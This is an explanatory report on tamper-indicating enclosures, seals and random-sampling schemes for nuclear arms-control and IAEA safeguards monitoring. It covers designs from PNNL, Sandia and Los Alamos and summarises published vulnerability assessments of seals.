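Engineers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States began building such containers in 1991. *Optical-Based Smart Structures for Tamper-Indicating Applications* (Sliva, Anheier and colleagues, 1996) describes the first, a plastic drawer in a shell, about the size of a thick paperback. The engineers sandwiched a loop of optical fiber between ordinary reinforcing fibers, which strengthened the wall, hid the optical fiber and served as decoys. A circuit sent infrared light around the loop 20 times a second, and opening the drawer broke the loop and set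 off a beeper. Closing the drawer reset the alarm. That did no harm in a demonstration, but in a host's storeroom it would have left inspectors with no evidence that the drawer had been opened.

PNNL's second container protected a video camera inside a steel box. The engineers wound fiber around six foam panels, using 650 metres for a single test panel. The panels needed holes for the camera's view, and the windings left a bare band where they parted around each hole. The team closed these gaps with flat spirals of fiber spliced into the panel.

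Later the laboratory worked with AWE on a version without power. No light travels through the optical fiber in its wall while the inspectors are away. When they return, they shine a light through the fiber, and a break shows that something has gone through the wall. Wynn, White and colleagues (2011), in *Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosures Incorporating Embedded Optical Fibre*, proposed this version for items on their way to dismantlement. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure* (2012) added a second design in acrylic plastic and also proposed using the enclosures for monitoring equipment that inspectors had already authenticated.

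Tanner, Anheier and colleagues (2015), in *Fiber Optic Tamper-Indicating Enclosure (TIE); A Case Study in Authentication*, describe the design's later development. The team wanted inspectors to be able to trust the enclosure and the equipment inside it for as long as both remained at the host's facility. In response to exercises and consultations with experts, the team changed the physical design of the box. In the 2014 fiscal year they concentrated on authentication, adding features that show whether the enclosure is genuine, because a host that had damaged the box could otherwise replace it with a copy. Much of the effort went into working out how an inspector would check these features.

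Tanner and colleagues think it is better to design authentication into equipment from the start than to build a tamper-indicating box and deal with authentication later. They developed the enclosure themselves and call the finished version robust, but their judgement does not establish how well it would withstand a state laboratory's attempts to defeat it.

### Sensors that detect an entry

Active enclosures use powered sensors to detect an intrusion as it happens. The most direct kind has an electrical circuit in its wall. The ceramic seal has conductive layers in its cap, and drilling through them changes the circuit. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has proposed wrapping a whole container in conductive fabric. Small electronic units would measure the fabric's resistance and report a change if someone cut it.

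Other sensors monitor the space inside. If a box is always dark, a light sensor can detect a hole. If the box holds gas under pressure, a pressure sensor can detect a leak, but the gas also responds to the weather. Skogmo (1989), in *TRACE*, describes a camera enclosure from Sandia that dealt with this by calculating the permitted pressure from the readings of four thermometers. In a sealed volume, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature. Suppose the makers fill the enclosure to 120 kilopascals at 20 degrees Celsius. At 30 degrees the pressure should be

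120 × 303 / 293 ≈ 124 kilopascals

A reading of 124 is then harmless, while a reading of 101, which is ordinary air pressure, means that the gas has escaped.

Unlike a hole in anodized aluminum, a change in light or pressure leaves no lasting mark. Once an intruder closes the box, for example, it is dark again. Smartt and Gastelum therefore require that the intruder either be unable to restore the original conditions or be unable to erase the record of the change. PNNL's beeper prevented neither. A sensor in a host's building needs a record that the host can't rewrite, and engineers usually protect it with a cryptographic key.

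### One sensor node from sealing to alarm

*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes Sandia's Chain of Custody Item Monitor, a small unit, or node, with sensors that can include a door switch, a motion detector and a camera. The node signs all its data where it collects them, and every message includes a number that increases each time. The enclosure around the node destroys the signing key if it detects tampering.

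As an invented example, suppose inspectors put one of these nodes, with a door switch, in the cabinet that holds their neutron detector. The node signs messages with a private key that never leaves it. The matching public key can check signatures but can't create them. The inspectors copy the public key to their own base station, close the cabinet and leave. Every minute, the node uses the host's network to send a signed message that the door is closed. A week later it sends message 10,080.

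The host now wants to open the cabinet. It could change a message on the network from "open" to "closed", but the signature would no longer match. It could replay recorded messages from the previous week, but the base station would already have received those numbers. If the host blocked the messages while the door was open, the base station might receive message 10,080 and then 10,141, and the inspectors would know that 60 messages, an hour's worth, were missing.

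The host needs the private key to send convincing messages while the door is open, so it drills into the node. The enclosure detects the drill and destroys the key. The host can repair the hole and even build a perfect copy of the node, but it can't produce another valid signature. The base station receives unsigned messages or none. The inspectors treat that as an alarm and ask to see the cabinet.

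The alarm works partly by going silent, which a dead battery or a damaged cable would also cause. The host might also claim that its network had failed. The signatures and numbers prevent the host from faking normal operation, but inspectors can't use them to determine what happened during the missing hour.

Brotz compares public-key signatures with an older arrangement in which the node and the base station share one secret key, so anyone who got into the base station could forge the node's messages. With a public key, the inspectors only need to make sure they have the right one, and it doesn't matter who else sees it. Public-key signatures take more computation, which matters for a device on batteries, so Sandia chose a more efficient type based on elliptic curves and designed its own low-power processor for it.

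### Destroying the key in time

This protection works only if the node erases its key before an intruder can reach it. Skogmo's team addressed this problem in the 1980s with TRACE, assuming an adversary with sophisticated resources and a complete set of design documents. TRACE was a fiberglass cylinder that housed a camera. Four optical fibers, each about 1.5 kilometres long, were wrapped around the cylinder under opaque epoxy, and two panes of stressed glass closed each end. A processor checked most of the 28 sensors, including ones for heat, magnetic fields and solvent vapour, about six times a second. It also tested each sensor by forcing it into its alarm state, so that an intruder could not disable one simply by cutting or shorting its wires.

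The inspectors installed a secret number, instead of a private key, while they knew the enclosure was secure. If the processor detected an intrusion, it erased the number. Inspectors could later expose a false report that the box was secure by requesting the number, which the processor could no longer reproduce. The number was three bytes long, so a host that guessed would have had one chance in about 16.8 million.

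Skogmo considered attacks that might be fast enough to stop the processor before it could erase anything, such as a high-speed bullet or a laser beam. The team therefore kept the number in a type of computer memory that loses its contents unless the processor keeps refreshing them, so that destroying the processor would also erase the number. The manufacturer said the memory needed refreshing every 4 milliseconds, but in the team's tests the chips kept their contents for up to 60 seconds, and for several minutes at 0 degrees. That was long enough for an intruder to open the box and connect a replacement circuit. The team damaged the chips with neutrons in a research reactor, which cut the time to 3 seconds at room temperature and 10 seconds at 0 degrees.

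This is a good reason to test enclosures instead of relying on their specifications. Security depended on the longest time the chip might retain data, but the data sheet gave the shortest time it was guaranteed to do so.

The electronic seal that the IAEA uses has similar protection. It sends a pulse of light through a fiber loop about every 125 milliseconds and records the time and duration of every opening. According to the IAEA, there was no known way in 2011 to splice the fiber between pulses. A foil of fine wire lining the housing detects drilling, and small switches detect attempts to open it. Either kind of intrusion makes the seal delete its keys and leaves it unusable. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, reserves enough power for the deletion.

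### What the IAEA requires of its own equipment

According to Tolk and colleagues, the IAEA's rule on sealing idle equipment in tamper-indicating enclosures covers shipment, installation and decommissioning as well as routine inspections. A locked cabinet alone doesn't satisfy the rule, because an adversary who gets past the lock could subtly change the hardware or software, or copy information, without leaving a trace.

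Equipment in use needs protection wherever data travel unsigned. At one plant, long cables ran between the sensors and the electronics that digitized their signals. The builders had not put the cables in tamper-indicating conduit, a protective pipe that shows whether someone has opened or cut it. When the mistake was discovered, workers had to retrofit several hundred metres of conduit. They also had to install sealed junction boxes, because they could pull cable only through limited lengths of conduit. Tolk and colleagues say the work cost far more than it would have during construction.

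The conduit also meant that inspectors had to keep checking both the pipe and the seals on the boxes. Putting the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work. Signed data need no conduit, so signing beside the sensor reduces the surface inspectors have to examine from hundreds of metres of pipe to, in the best case, one box.

The IAEA's surveillance camera follows this approach. The Next Generation Surveillance System, which the agency planned to bring into routine use from 2012, keeps its optical sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic keys in a core module with active tamper detection. The camera around the core has a tamper-indicating housing and further layers of passive and active protection, and according to Fournier, three layers of cryptography protect the data. Outside companies can replace parts without risking the authenticity of the images, because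 everything the images depend on is in the sealed core. This relaxes the strict rule that only IAEA personnel may maintain security-critical parts, since far fewer parts are critical.

An enclosure can't protect what is outside it. Someone could hold a photograph of an undisturbed storage hall in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the false picture. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder for its older cameras to counter this kind of tampering.

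The agency combines methods on other devices too. Its online enrichment monitor measures the uranium gas flowing through an enrichment plant's pipes. All the monitor's components are in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, and a special paint shows attempts to tamper with them. The IAEA first installed the monitor at Natanz in Iran in January 2016.

### Choosing between passive and active protection

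The main drawback of passive enclosures is that someone has to visit them. Tolk and colleagues call for systematic and random inspections of every tamper-indicating surface. Each inspection requires an inspector to enter the plant under escort, and the operator has to put up scaffolding to reach some surfaces. *Development of tamper-indicating devices* (2025) notes that methods for sealed metal containers of nuclear material still rely on visual inspection and manual inventories. An inspector may also have to decide whether a scratch came from a drill or a trolley. If the inspector finds a hole, nothing shows when the intruder made it, so every reading since the previous visit is in doubt.

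Schanfein, Denslow and Larimer (2018), in *Active Tamper Detection for Secure Enclosures*, think that passive cabinets may be acceptable inside an organisation's own buildings but are more of a problem for the IAEA, which leaves its cabinets around the world. They discuss cabinets that would detect tampering, record it and, where practical, report it to headquarters. Tolk and colleagues also prefer active measures. If there are enough active measures, in several layers, inspectors may need to examine the passive features only when something has gone wrong.

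But active enclosures need power for as long as the inspectors are away. The main batteries in the IAEA's electronic seal last two years, although an external supply can extend that. American inspectors had no access to Russian storerooms for almost six years before New START expired. The IAEA seal, running only on batteries, would presumably have stopped monitoring its fiber loop in the first half of that period, while a passive enclosure would have kept any evidence of intrusion.

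Enclosures with sensors also produce false alarms, and a host can exploit them. Skogmo worried that an adversary would beam radio energy at TRACE to set it off repeatedly until nobody believed its alarms, and the team added a circuit to detect such interference. When the operators reset the enclosure after an alarm, it checked its sensors and from then on ignored any that were faulty, so that a broken sensor would not disable the whole device. A host that damaged one sensor and passed off the alarm as a malfunction would then have had one fewer sensor to defeat. Skogmo's solution was to put the cameras in groups, each in view of another, so that the operators could see what had caused an alarm before they reset anything.

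The inspector also has to authenticate the sensors, processor and software. A tamper sensor can contain a hidden switch, unlike a sheet of anodized aluminum. The host has to examine the electronics too, and it may object much more to a powered transmitter next to a sensitive site than to a painted box. Even routine status messages can reveal weaknesses. The IAEA notes that an adversary could learn from a report of a failed backup battery that this is a good time to cut the main power, so it wants such reports kept confidential until a technician has fixed the fault.

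The choice between passive and active protection depends on the device. A passive enclosure suits a neutron detector that spends months switched off in a storeroom, because the enclosure needs no power and inspectors can examine it when they come to use the detector. Active protection is better for a monitor that runs all day in a host's building, where it already has electricity and usually a data link, and where inspectors may not see it for months. Such a monitor should have passive features as well. TRACE had both kinds of protection. Its makers recorded the stress pattern in each glass pane before assembly, and they deployed cylinders with up to two of the four fibers already broken at measured points. An intruder who replaced the glass or rewound the cylinder would not have known which stress pattern or breaks to reproduce.

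Those records were for cases the alarm alone could not resolve. If TRACE indicated an intrusion during storage, Skogmo expected the inspectors to take it apart, look for added electronics and compare the glass and fibers with the originals. Tolk and colleagues require every safeguards system to have a recovery plan of this kind, written in advance, that gives the steps for re-establishing the system's authenticity after a possible breach.

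## The case for random examination and replacement

A recovery plan helps only if inspectors know that something has gone wrong. If a host can open an enclosure and close it again without leaving a mark, the inspectors will find it apparently intact at every visit and may rely on an altered device for years.

Inspectors can assume that no container protects a device for long, and keep taking randomly chosen devices home to dismantle, replacing them with new ones. Kouzes and colleagues call random selection a powerful tool because a host that tampers with a module knows that the inspectors will examine one of the same kind in private. START let inspectors choose among the stored sets but never required them to dismantle a working one.

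### The Los Alamos scheme

MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, developed their 2012 scheme for the attribute measurement system, a more sensitive instrument than the neutron detector. The system measures the radiation from a warhead or its parts, compares the result with agreed thresholds, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. An information barrier, with layers of hardware, software and procedure, keeps the underlying readings from them. As with simpler equipment, each side wants the last private access to the system.

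The scheme has six steps, and the parties use one copy of the system for the measurement and a different one for the examination.

| Step | What the parties do | Whom it reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Joint development | Design the system together, share as much of the building and testing as possible, and each keep an identical reference copy | Both |
| Certification | The host examines several finished copies | Host |
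| Random selection | The inspectors choose one copy to use and at least one to take home, and any others become spares under joint seal | Inspector |
| Hardware authentication | The inspectors examine the copies they took home | Inspector |
| Functional test | Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's facility | Inspector |
| Use | Both sides measure the declared item with the chosen copy | Both |

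Suppose the host has certified five copies. The inspectors choose copy 4 for the measurement and copy 2 to take home, and copies 1, 3 and 5 go into storage under both sides' seals. The host has no reason to care which copies the inspectors choose, because it has already examined all five. The inspectors never open copy 4, but they can examine copy 2 however they like. If copy 2 matches the agreed design and all five copies are identical, copy 4 matches the design too.

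This works only if nobody changes copy 4 or copy 2 after the choice. The host has to keep custody of copy 4 from certification until the measurement so that the certification stays valid, and the inspectors have to keep custody of it from the moment they choose it. The inspectors also have to guard copy 2 on the way home, because otherwise the host could swap it for a clean one at the airport and defeat the examination.

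With so few copies, a host still has a fair chance of cheating successfully. If it secretly alters two of the five during certification, it succeeds when the inspectors use an altered copy (2 chances in 5) and take home an unaltered one (then 3 chances in 4), a combined chance of 30 percent. It also runs a 40 percent risk that the inspectors take an altered copy back to their laboratory. Altering more or fewer copies doesn't improve its chance of success. Having ten copies instead of five would reduce the host's best chance only to 28 percent, but if the inspectors took home two of the five, it would fall to 20 percent.

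The functional test adds less protection than it did for START's detectors. Inspectors can check a neutron detector with a small source, but an attribute measurement system is built to measure several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the test has to take place in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues think the two sides could create reference objects that the host owns and the inspectors trust. But they find it hard to see how anyone could put one into the system without the host knowing which one it was, and a host that knew could make the system give the correct result for that object. A pulse generator could test the electronics but not the detectors. So most of the inspectors' confidence has to come from the copy they dismantle.

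Parts of the scheme have precedents. Hoibraten (2011) describes an information barrier that Britain and Norway designed together from cheap commercial components. They built one prototype of it in each country. In an exercise that the UK government (2012) described, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but accepted random selection and a confirmatory inspection. The inspectors also chose at random which seals to use. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that the full procedure needed more work, and wrote that people often invoke random selection without understanding its practical details.

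### Equipment that inspectors can sample

Random selection is much easier if the engineers have planned for it. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) covers equipment that Russia was to build so that the United States could monitor a store of weapons plutonium at Mayak. Because Russia, as the host, would supply everything, the guidelines relied on detailed documents, functional tests, random selection and private testing of duplicates.

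The guidelines call for identical, modular parts throughout a system, so that inspectors can remove a single circuit board instead of a whole machine. Production runs have to cover the system itself, its spares, several copies for inspection and some for the archive. According to the guidelines, random selection "will consume considerable spares", and planners have to allow for this.

The smallest useful unit for random selection is the memory chip that holds the software. Geelhood and colleagues prefer a type that the maker can program only once. Inspectors pick one chip for the machine and another to take home, where they compare it bit by bit with a trusted copy. Any chip that inspectors may select should sit in a socket, and the others should be soldered to the board. Sockets presumably help tamperers too, since anyone who gets inside the box can swap a chip in seconds.

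The guidelines' preferred method for on-site checks keeps every chip in the building. The inspectors enter a number they have chosen, and the machine uses it and the contents of its memory to calculate a short string of characters. The inspectors do the same calculation with their trusted copy. If the host has changed even one bit of the software, the strings should differ. The host can't prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know the number. But altered software could keep a copy of the original and run the calculation on that, which may be one reason the guidelines call for engineers to disable or erase all unused memory.

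Software upgrades follow similar rules. Both parties receive identical copies of the software well before the change to examine in private. On the day of the upgrade, the inspectors choose at random which copy of the host-supplied software to take away.

### The chance of catching an alteration

When an agreement involves many devices, the inspectors can calculate how likely a random sample is to include an altered one. Let N be the number of devices, k the number the host has altered, and n the number the inspectors examine. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a.

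The inspectors can choose their sample in C(N, n) ways, all equally likely. They miss every altered device only if the whole sample comes from the N − k sound ones, which can happen in C(N − k, n) ways. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing everything, so the chance of catching at least one altered device is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose the host has altered 5 of 100 devices and the inspectors examine 10 at random. About 10.1 trillion of the 17.3 trillion possible samples contain no altered device, so the inspectors have about a 58 percent chance of missing all five and a 42 percent chance of catching at least one.

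Considering the altered devices one at a time gives the same figure. The sample misses the first with probability 90/100. If it has missed all the earlier ones, it misses the second, third, fourth and fifth with probabilities 89/99, 88/98, 87/97 and 86/96. The product of the five fractions is 0.58.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many devices the host has to alter. Examining 10 of the 100 devices would catch a host that altered 20 of them about 90 percent of the time, but would catch a host that altered only one 10 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a host that altered five, the inspectors would have to examine 45. Sampling therefore works best when cheating requires altering many devices, and does little against a host that needs to alter only one.

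Repeating the examination makes detection much more likely. If the inspectors replace the ten devices each time and the host leaves its five alterations in place, each new random sample has the same 42 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance of the host escaping detection on five visits in a row is 0.58⁵, or about 7 percent. Each visit may also remove an altered device from service, even if the laboratory does not recognise the alteration.

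Whether a 42 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a host depends on what it would lose. A state might find even a 10 percent chance too risky if it expects its partner to leave the treaty, but might accept a much higher one if it expects only a diplomatic protest. Kouzes and colleagues advise the inspecting side to assess what the host would lose and how it might cheat before deciding how much checking to do.

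### When an examination misses the alteration

The formula assumes, generously, that an examination always finds an alteration if there is one. A laboratory can compare software with a trusted copy almost without error, since one wrong bit is enough to fail it. Hardware is harder to check. Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons like this from functional ones, in which an examiner judges whether a finished circuit board does everything in the agreed design and nothing more. He expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt, even when the board appears to match.

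If the laboratory recognises only half of the altered devices it examines, the 42 percent in the example falls to about 23 percent. Brotz proposes measuring such error rates directly by having one organisation make sound and altered versions of a design and another try to tell them apart. That seems worth doing before anyone relies on the formula, though the test can only cover alterations that somebody has thought of.

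The laboratory could also wrongly condemn sound devices. If it did so 2 percent of the time, a sample of ten from an honest host would produce at least one false accusation 18 percent of the time. Geelhood and colleagues considered a similar problem in sampling the plutonium containers at Mayak. Inspectors who tolerate a few failures to allow for measurement errors learn very little about the rest, so they should measure the failed containers again. They could also re-examine a suspect device, if the first examination hasn't destroyed it.

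A correct finding may also be hard to prove. The inspectors examine the device alone in their own laboratory, so the host can claim that the inspectors altered it. The reference copies from joint development would show that the device differed from the design, but not who had changed it. It might help a little if both sides photographed and weighed each device together when it is selected. A safer rule would be for the laboratory to stop when it finds something and invite the host to watch the rest of the examination.

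### Choosing after the host has finished

The sample has to be unpredictable. If inspectors always take the unit nearest the door, or never take one that would need a ladder, the host learns which devices it can safely alter. Inspectors could avoid this by numbering the devices and rolling dice to choose among them.

Inspectors also have to choose after the host's last chance to touch the devices. If the inspectors in the Los Alamos scheme announced their choice before certification, the host could alter the copy they would use and leave the copy they would take home alone. The right order is easy to arrange in that scheme because certification has a definite end. It is harder to arrange for an installed device like the network monitor, because the host's technicians work around it every day. A host that learns at the gate which unit the inspectors want might reach it first and swap in a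 clean one, so it would be better for the inspectors to choose on the spot and go straight to the device.

Even then, the result applies only to the day of selection. Geelhood and colleagues say that a random sample of the Mayak containers supports conclusions about the unexamined ones only if nobody can alter or mix the containers between visits. The same is true of monitoring equipment. If the laboratory finds all ten sampled devices sound, the host could still alter the other 90 the following week, so the inspectors need seals to keep the result valid after the day of selection, and further samples to check that the seals are working.

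### Copies that really are identical

Examining one copy of a device is useful only if the other copies are the same. Geelhood and colleagues point out that a host could order two visually identical custom chips with different functions and swap them when it wanted to. They therefore discourage custom chips whose internal programming nobody can read out. They also ask for records of every component's lot number and production run, and want the manufacturer's original markings left visible.

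Innocent differences between units also cause trouble. If a manufacturer revises a chip partway through a production run, inspectors have to decide whether an unfamiliar component is a revision or a substitution. Tolk describes buying enough of the critical parts from a single lot to last the whole agreement, which would avoid many of these questions.

MacArthur and colleagues allow neither side to put secret keys in the design. But a network monitor that signs its records has to hold a key, and each unit should have its own so that the loss of one doesn't compromise the rest. Copies of the monitor would therefore differ at least in their keys. Inspectors would have to show that nothing else differed, even though the device is designed to destroy its key when someone opens it.

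### Cost and supply

The most obvious objection is the expense, since the parties have to build several machines to use one. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection and the custody it requires can become "cumbersome and expensive" if carried to extremes, and that nobody had fully explored how much confidence the extra spending adds.

In their 2010 paper on random selection, MacArthur and colleagues suggest building the equipment from small modules, such as a neutron detector made of six polyethylene slabs that the parties would assemble on site. Inspectors could take away one slab instead of a large and costly detector, and a few spare slabs would be cheaper than a second machine. MacArthur's group thought size had become a greater concern than complexity, because a laboratory with enough time can take apart even a complicated module if the inspectors can get it home. But very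 small modules are easy to lose track of during selection. Examining modules separately can also miss problems because, as Kouzes and colleagues point out, parts that work correctly alone may not do so when connected.

Geelhood and colleagues answer the cost objection differently. They argue that if inspectors can't establish that a measuring system is credible, trusting the host's declaration about its plutonium would be much cheaper than building the system and then trusting the host's declaration about the system. This is a good argument for paying for some authentication, but it doesn't show how many copies are enough.

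Supply may be a bigger problem than the price of any one machine. Tolk notes that laboratory tests often destroy the sample, and that examined units never return to service. Even an undamaged unit would have spent weeks alone with the inspectors, so the host would have to certify it again. If inspectors take ten of 100 devices every three months, they will use up 40 a year and 400 in a decade, four times the number installed. Few electronic components stay on the market that long, so the parties would have to buy most of the parts at the start, as the 2001 guidelines recommend, and store them securely.

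Random examination reduces the parties' reliance on seals but does not end it, because the spare devices would sit for years in sealed containers, probably on the host's territory. The inspectors could include spares in the random sample, but that would use up even more devices. They could also bring new devices from home on each visit, but the host would then need time to certify them.

### Secrets in a device taken home

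A host has good reason to refuse when inspectors ask to take away a device that has measured a warhead, because the device's memory might hold traces of the readings, perhaps unintentionally. Tolk therefore excludes equipment from random removal once it has measured a sensitive item.

The Los Alamos scheme avoids the difficulty by letting inspectors take home only copies that have never measured anything. The host loses nothing by letting them go, and the inspectors already know the design. MacArthur and colleagues add a design rule that no part of the system may keep sensitive information when switched off. A host might not trust that rule enough to hand over a used machine, but the rule still reduces the damage if a machine goes missing.

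The drawback is that inspectors can't examine a copy once it has been used for a measurement. If the host altered copy 4 after its first measurement, no later random selection would bring that copy to the inspectors' laboratory. Kouzes and colleagues suggest that inspectors select components, such as program chips, while a system is in operation. A host should be more willing to give up a chip that can be programmed only once than one that can store new data, but would still have to be convinced that the chip held nothing except the program.

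Random examination is therefore easier for devices that collect little of value to an adversary. START's neutron detector recorded only counts that the inspectors were entitled to see. The network monitor falls in between. To protect customers' data, the host might insist on wiping the monitor's memory before removal, which could also erase evidence of tampering. One compromise would be to store the traffic records and the program in separate modules, so that the host could keep the records and the inspectors could take the program.

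Benz and Tolk (2018) go further in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*. They propose dividing a system into modules and having the party that cares most about each module supply it in a way the other party can still trust. They think this could be a major breakthrough, even for equipment with complex programmable parts. If it works, the host could keep control of the parts that handle its secrets, and the inspectors would need fewer copies to sample.

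## Can a state open a seal or enclosure without leaving a trace?

A state can open most ordinary seals without leaving a trace, and so can others with fewer resources. The physicist Roger Johnston led Vulnerability Assessment Teams at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos from 1992 and later Argonne. His teams tried to open seals and leave them looking untouched, and they found at least one way past each of the 244 designs in their published totals. There is much less public evidence about the best enclosures.

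### Results for 244 designs

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, the Los Alamos team's first study, covered 79 designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, raised the number to 94, which included three electronic seals, two fiber-optic seals and two secure containers. They demonstrated 132 successful attacks, which took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes. Tools, supplies and services cost from 15 cents to $750.

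Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, described 289 attacks in a study of 198 seals, again with no survivors. By 2008 the total had reached 244 designs and 393 attacks, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. The team timed one well-practised person working alone. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, gave these figures for the 244 designs:

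| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of seals took far more effort than the rest. Johnston and Garcia say that some attacks needed considerable practice and the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but that many did not. A host with a national laboratory could meet any of these requirements, and it would have months to work.

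More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. Across the 393 attacks, the correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in defeat time. On the team's fitted line, an extra $1,000 in price corresponded to an extra four and a half minutes. Electronic seals did not do substantially better than cheap mechanical ones.

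About 19 percent of the designs, or some 46, had a role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, say that the team had by then defeated at least 20 seals in nuclear use somewhere in the world. But the published averages combine safeguards seals with the kind a courier puts on a bag, so they don't show whether the safeguards seals took 43 seconds or two hours to defeat.

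The team's definition of a defeat also limits the conclusions the totals support. Johnston and Garcia counted an attack as successful if it left no evidence that the inspection protocol used for that seal could detect. Each result therefore applies to a seal and its inspection protocol together, and a more careful inspection might have caught some of the attacks. The totals also leave out how often each attack failed. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge "serious limitations" in any assessment of this kind, including their own.

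The Argonne figures suggest that better checking would help a great deal. The team found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 percent of the attacks, and these more often changed how people install and inspect a seal than the seal itself. Another 27 percent had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive, and the remaining 13 percent fell into neither group. According to the 2002 study, users almost never make even the simple changes.

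### Seals made for a different adversary

Johnston and Maerli (2003) argue in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that treaty monitoring adopted seals designed for a different purpose. The IAEA's metal cup seal and the T-1 seal were both American designs for protecting American nuclear material. In domestic use, the people who apply the seal own the building and the adversary is a thief or a disloyal employee, whereas an international inspector applies the seal in a building that belongs to the adversary.

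Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can draw on a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. A thief who gets caught may go to prison, whereas an official who opens a seal on government orders is unlikely to face a legal penalty. The host may refuse to let foreigners handle its containers, in which case its own staff attach the seals while the inspectors watch. According to Johnston and Maerli, no seal in 2003 was designed to expose a dishonest installer. They question the IAEA's practice of leaving verification equipment and calibration standards unattended in the inspected facility, because they doubt that current seals are good enough for it.

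Staff at the US national laboratories replied that the IAEA had adopted the two seals only after modifications. Johnston's team examined the modified seals and judged the changes "very minor". This account comes only from the critics, who don't list the changes. The team also found that minor, low-cost modifications would make most seals much harder to attack, so the size of the changes doesn't show whether they worked. They could have been enough if they blocked the most likely attacks, but useless if the laboratories had made them for some other reason.

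The complaint about the adversary is stronger because it holds regardless of what the laboratories changed. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found that few seals seemed to have been designed with disarmament in mind. A good record against burglars doesn't show that a seal would withstand the people who would attack it in a host's storeroom.

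### The metal cup seal

The cup seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a single-use copper and brass device the size of a coin that closes around the ends of a wire loop. Before it leaves the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, staff put solder inside it, scratch the solder and photograph the scratches. An inspector later cuts the wire, perhaps after several years, and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the scratches with the photograph.

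The scratches show whether the returned seal is the original. Examiners judge separately whether anyone opened it while it was away. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that they look at the seal and feel it for anything that worries them, and she called the process "relatively subjective".

Examiners also have many seals to check. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 in 2021, on nuclear material, plant equipment and its own monitoring devices. Smartt estimates that examining returned cup seals takes about two members of staff. If nearly all the 17,000 were cup seals, each examiner would have handled about 39 every working day, at roughly 12 minutes each. That may be enough time to match a photograph, but it is little time to look for a skilled repair.

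The delay is also a problem for stored instruments. START allowed four hours for choosing a detector, and a result from a laboratory in another country would have arrived long after that.

The IAEA has therefore adopted the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, a replacement that inspectors can check on the spot. It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, has a unique pattern etched into its surface, and needs no battery or tools to attach. When an inspector fits one, a reader with its own lens and lighting takes three reference photographs, which go to the IAEA with details of the location. At a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the two sets. Nicolette Seyffert, who works on the project at the IAEA, says that any tampering is immediately obvious. Independent attacks on the seal would be a better test of this than the agency's own description.

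The new seal was in pilot use when Nuclear Engineering International reported on it. The agency planned to expand its use over the following months and eventually replace every cup seal. It is unclear how far the replacement had progressed by 2026, so cup seals may still be in use.

### Judging by eye

Moving from touch to photographs makes sense, because experts do poorly when they have nothing to compare. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describes a test at a conference on security seals in California. An undergraduate tampered with some food and drug packages using readily available tools, and 72 tamper-detection experts tried to identify them. They did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is very different from a nuclear seal, and the experts had no photographs of the packages in their original state.

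In another experiment, the Los Alamos team made imitations of ancient clay seals and asked volunteers to pick them out. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. Although they knew that genuine impressions greatly outnumbered fakes, they tended to mistake far too many genuine ones for fakes. The fakes were 7.5 to 9.5 percent smaller on average, depending on the material, so the volunteers might have caught many of them by measuring them against an original, but nobody had told them to check the size.

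The clay seals also show that suspicion alone doesn't make an inspector accurate, because an inspector who expects cheating may mistake an accidental scratch for tampering.

### Marks that nobody made on purpose

The best public evidence on innocent damage comes from tests for the Russian plutonium store at Mayak, where seals might have had to last 50 years. *TID Environmental Performance Testing In Support of the Mayak Fissile Material Storage* (Tanner, Undem and colleagues, 2002) reports tests of eight commercial seals at PNNL. Five were adhesive seals and three were loop seals: the metal cup, a version of it with an electronic serial number, and the Cobra, whose fiber-optic cable forms a unique pattern when the inspector closes it.

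The engineers used 70 units of each type for most of the tests. If a seal's true failure rate were 3.2 percent, all 70 would pass with a probability of 0.968⁷⁰, or about 10 percent. A clean result therefore gave them 90 percent confidence that the rate was below 3.2 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent with the same confidence, they would have needed 230 units.

| Test | Failures | Marks on seals that passed |
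|---|---|---|
| Gamma and neutron radiation | None | About 14 of the 70 cup seals turned a darker brown |
| Four days at −20 °C | None | Slight bubbling in several adhesive seals |
| Four days at 50 °C | None | Five cup seals changed color |
| Ten days between 5 and 50 °C at 90 percent humidity | None | The earlier bubbling disappeared |
| 23 kg hanging from the loop for a minute | One cup seal, one electronic cup seal, three Cobras | None reported |
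| 2.3 kg dropped 30 cm on the loop | Nine cup seals, seven electronic cup seals | Torn or stretched wire holes in almost all the cup seals of both kinds |
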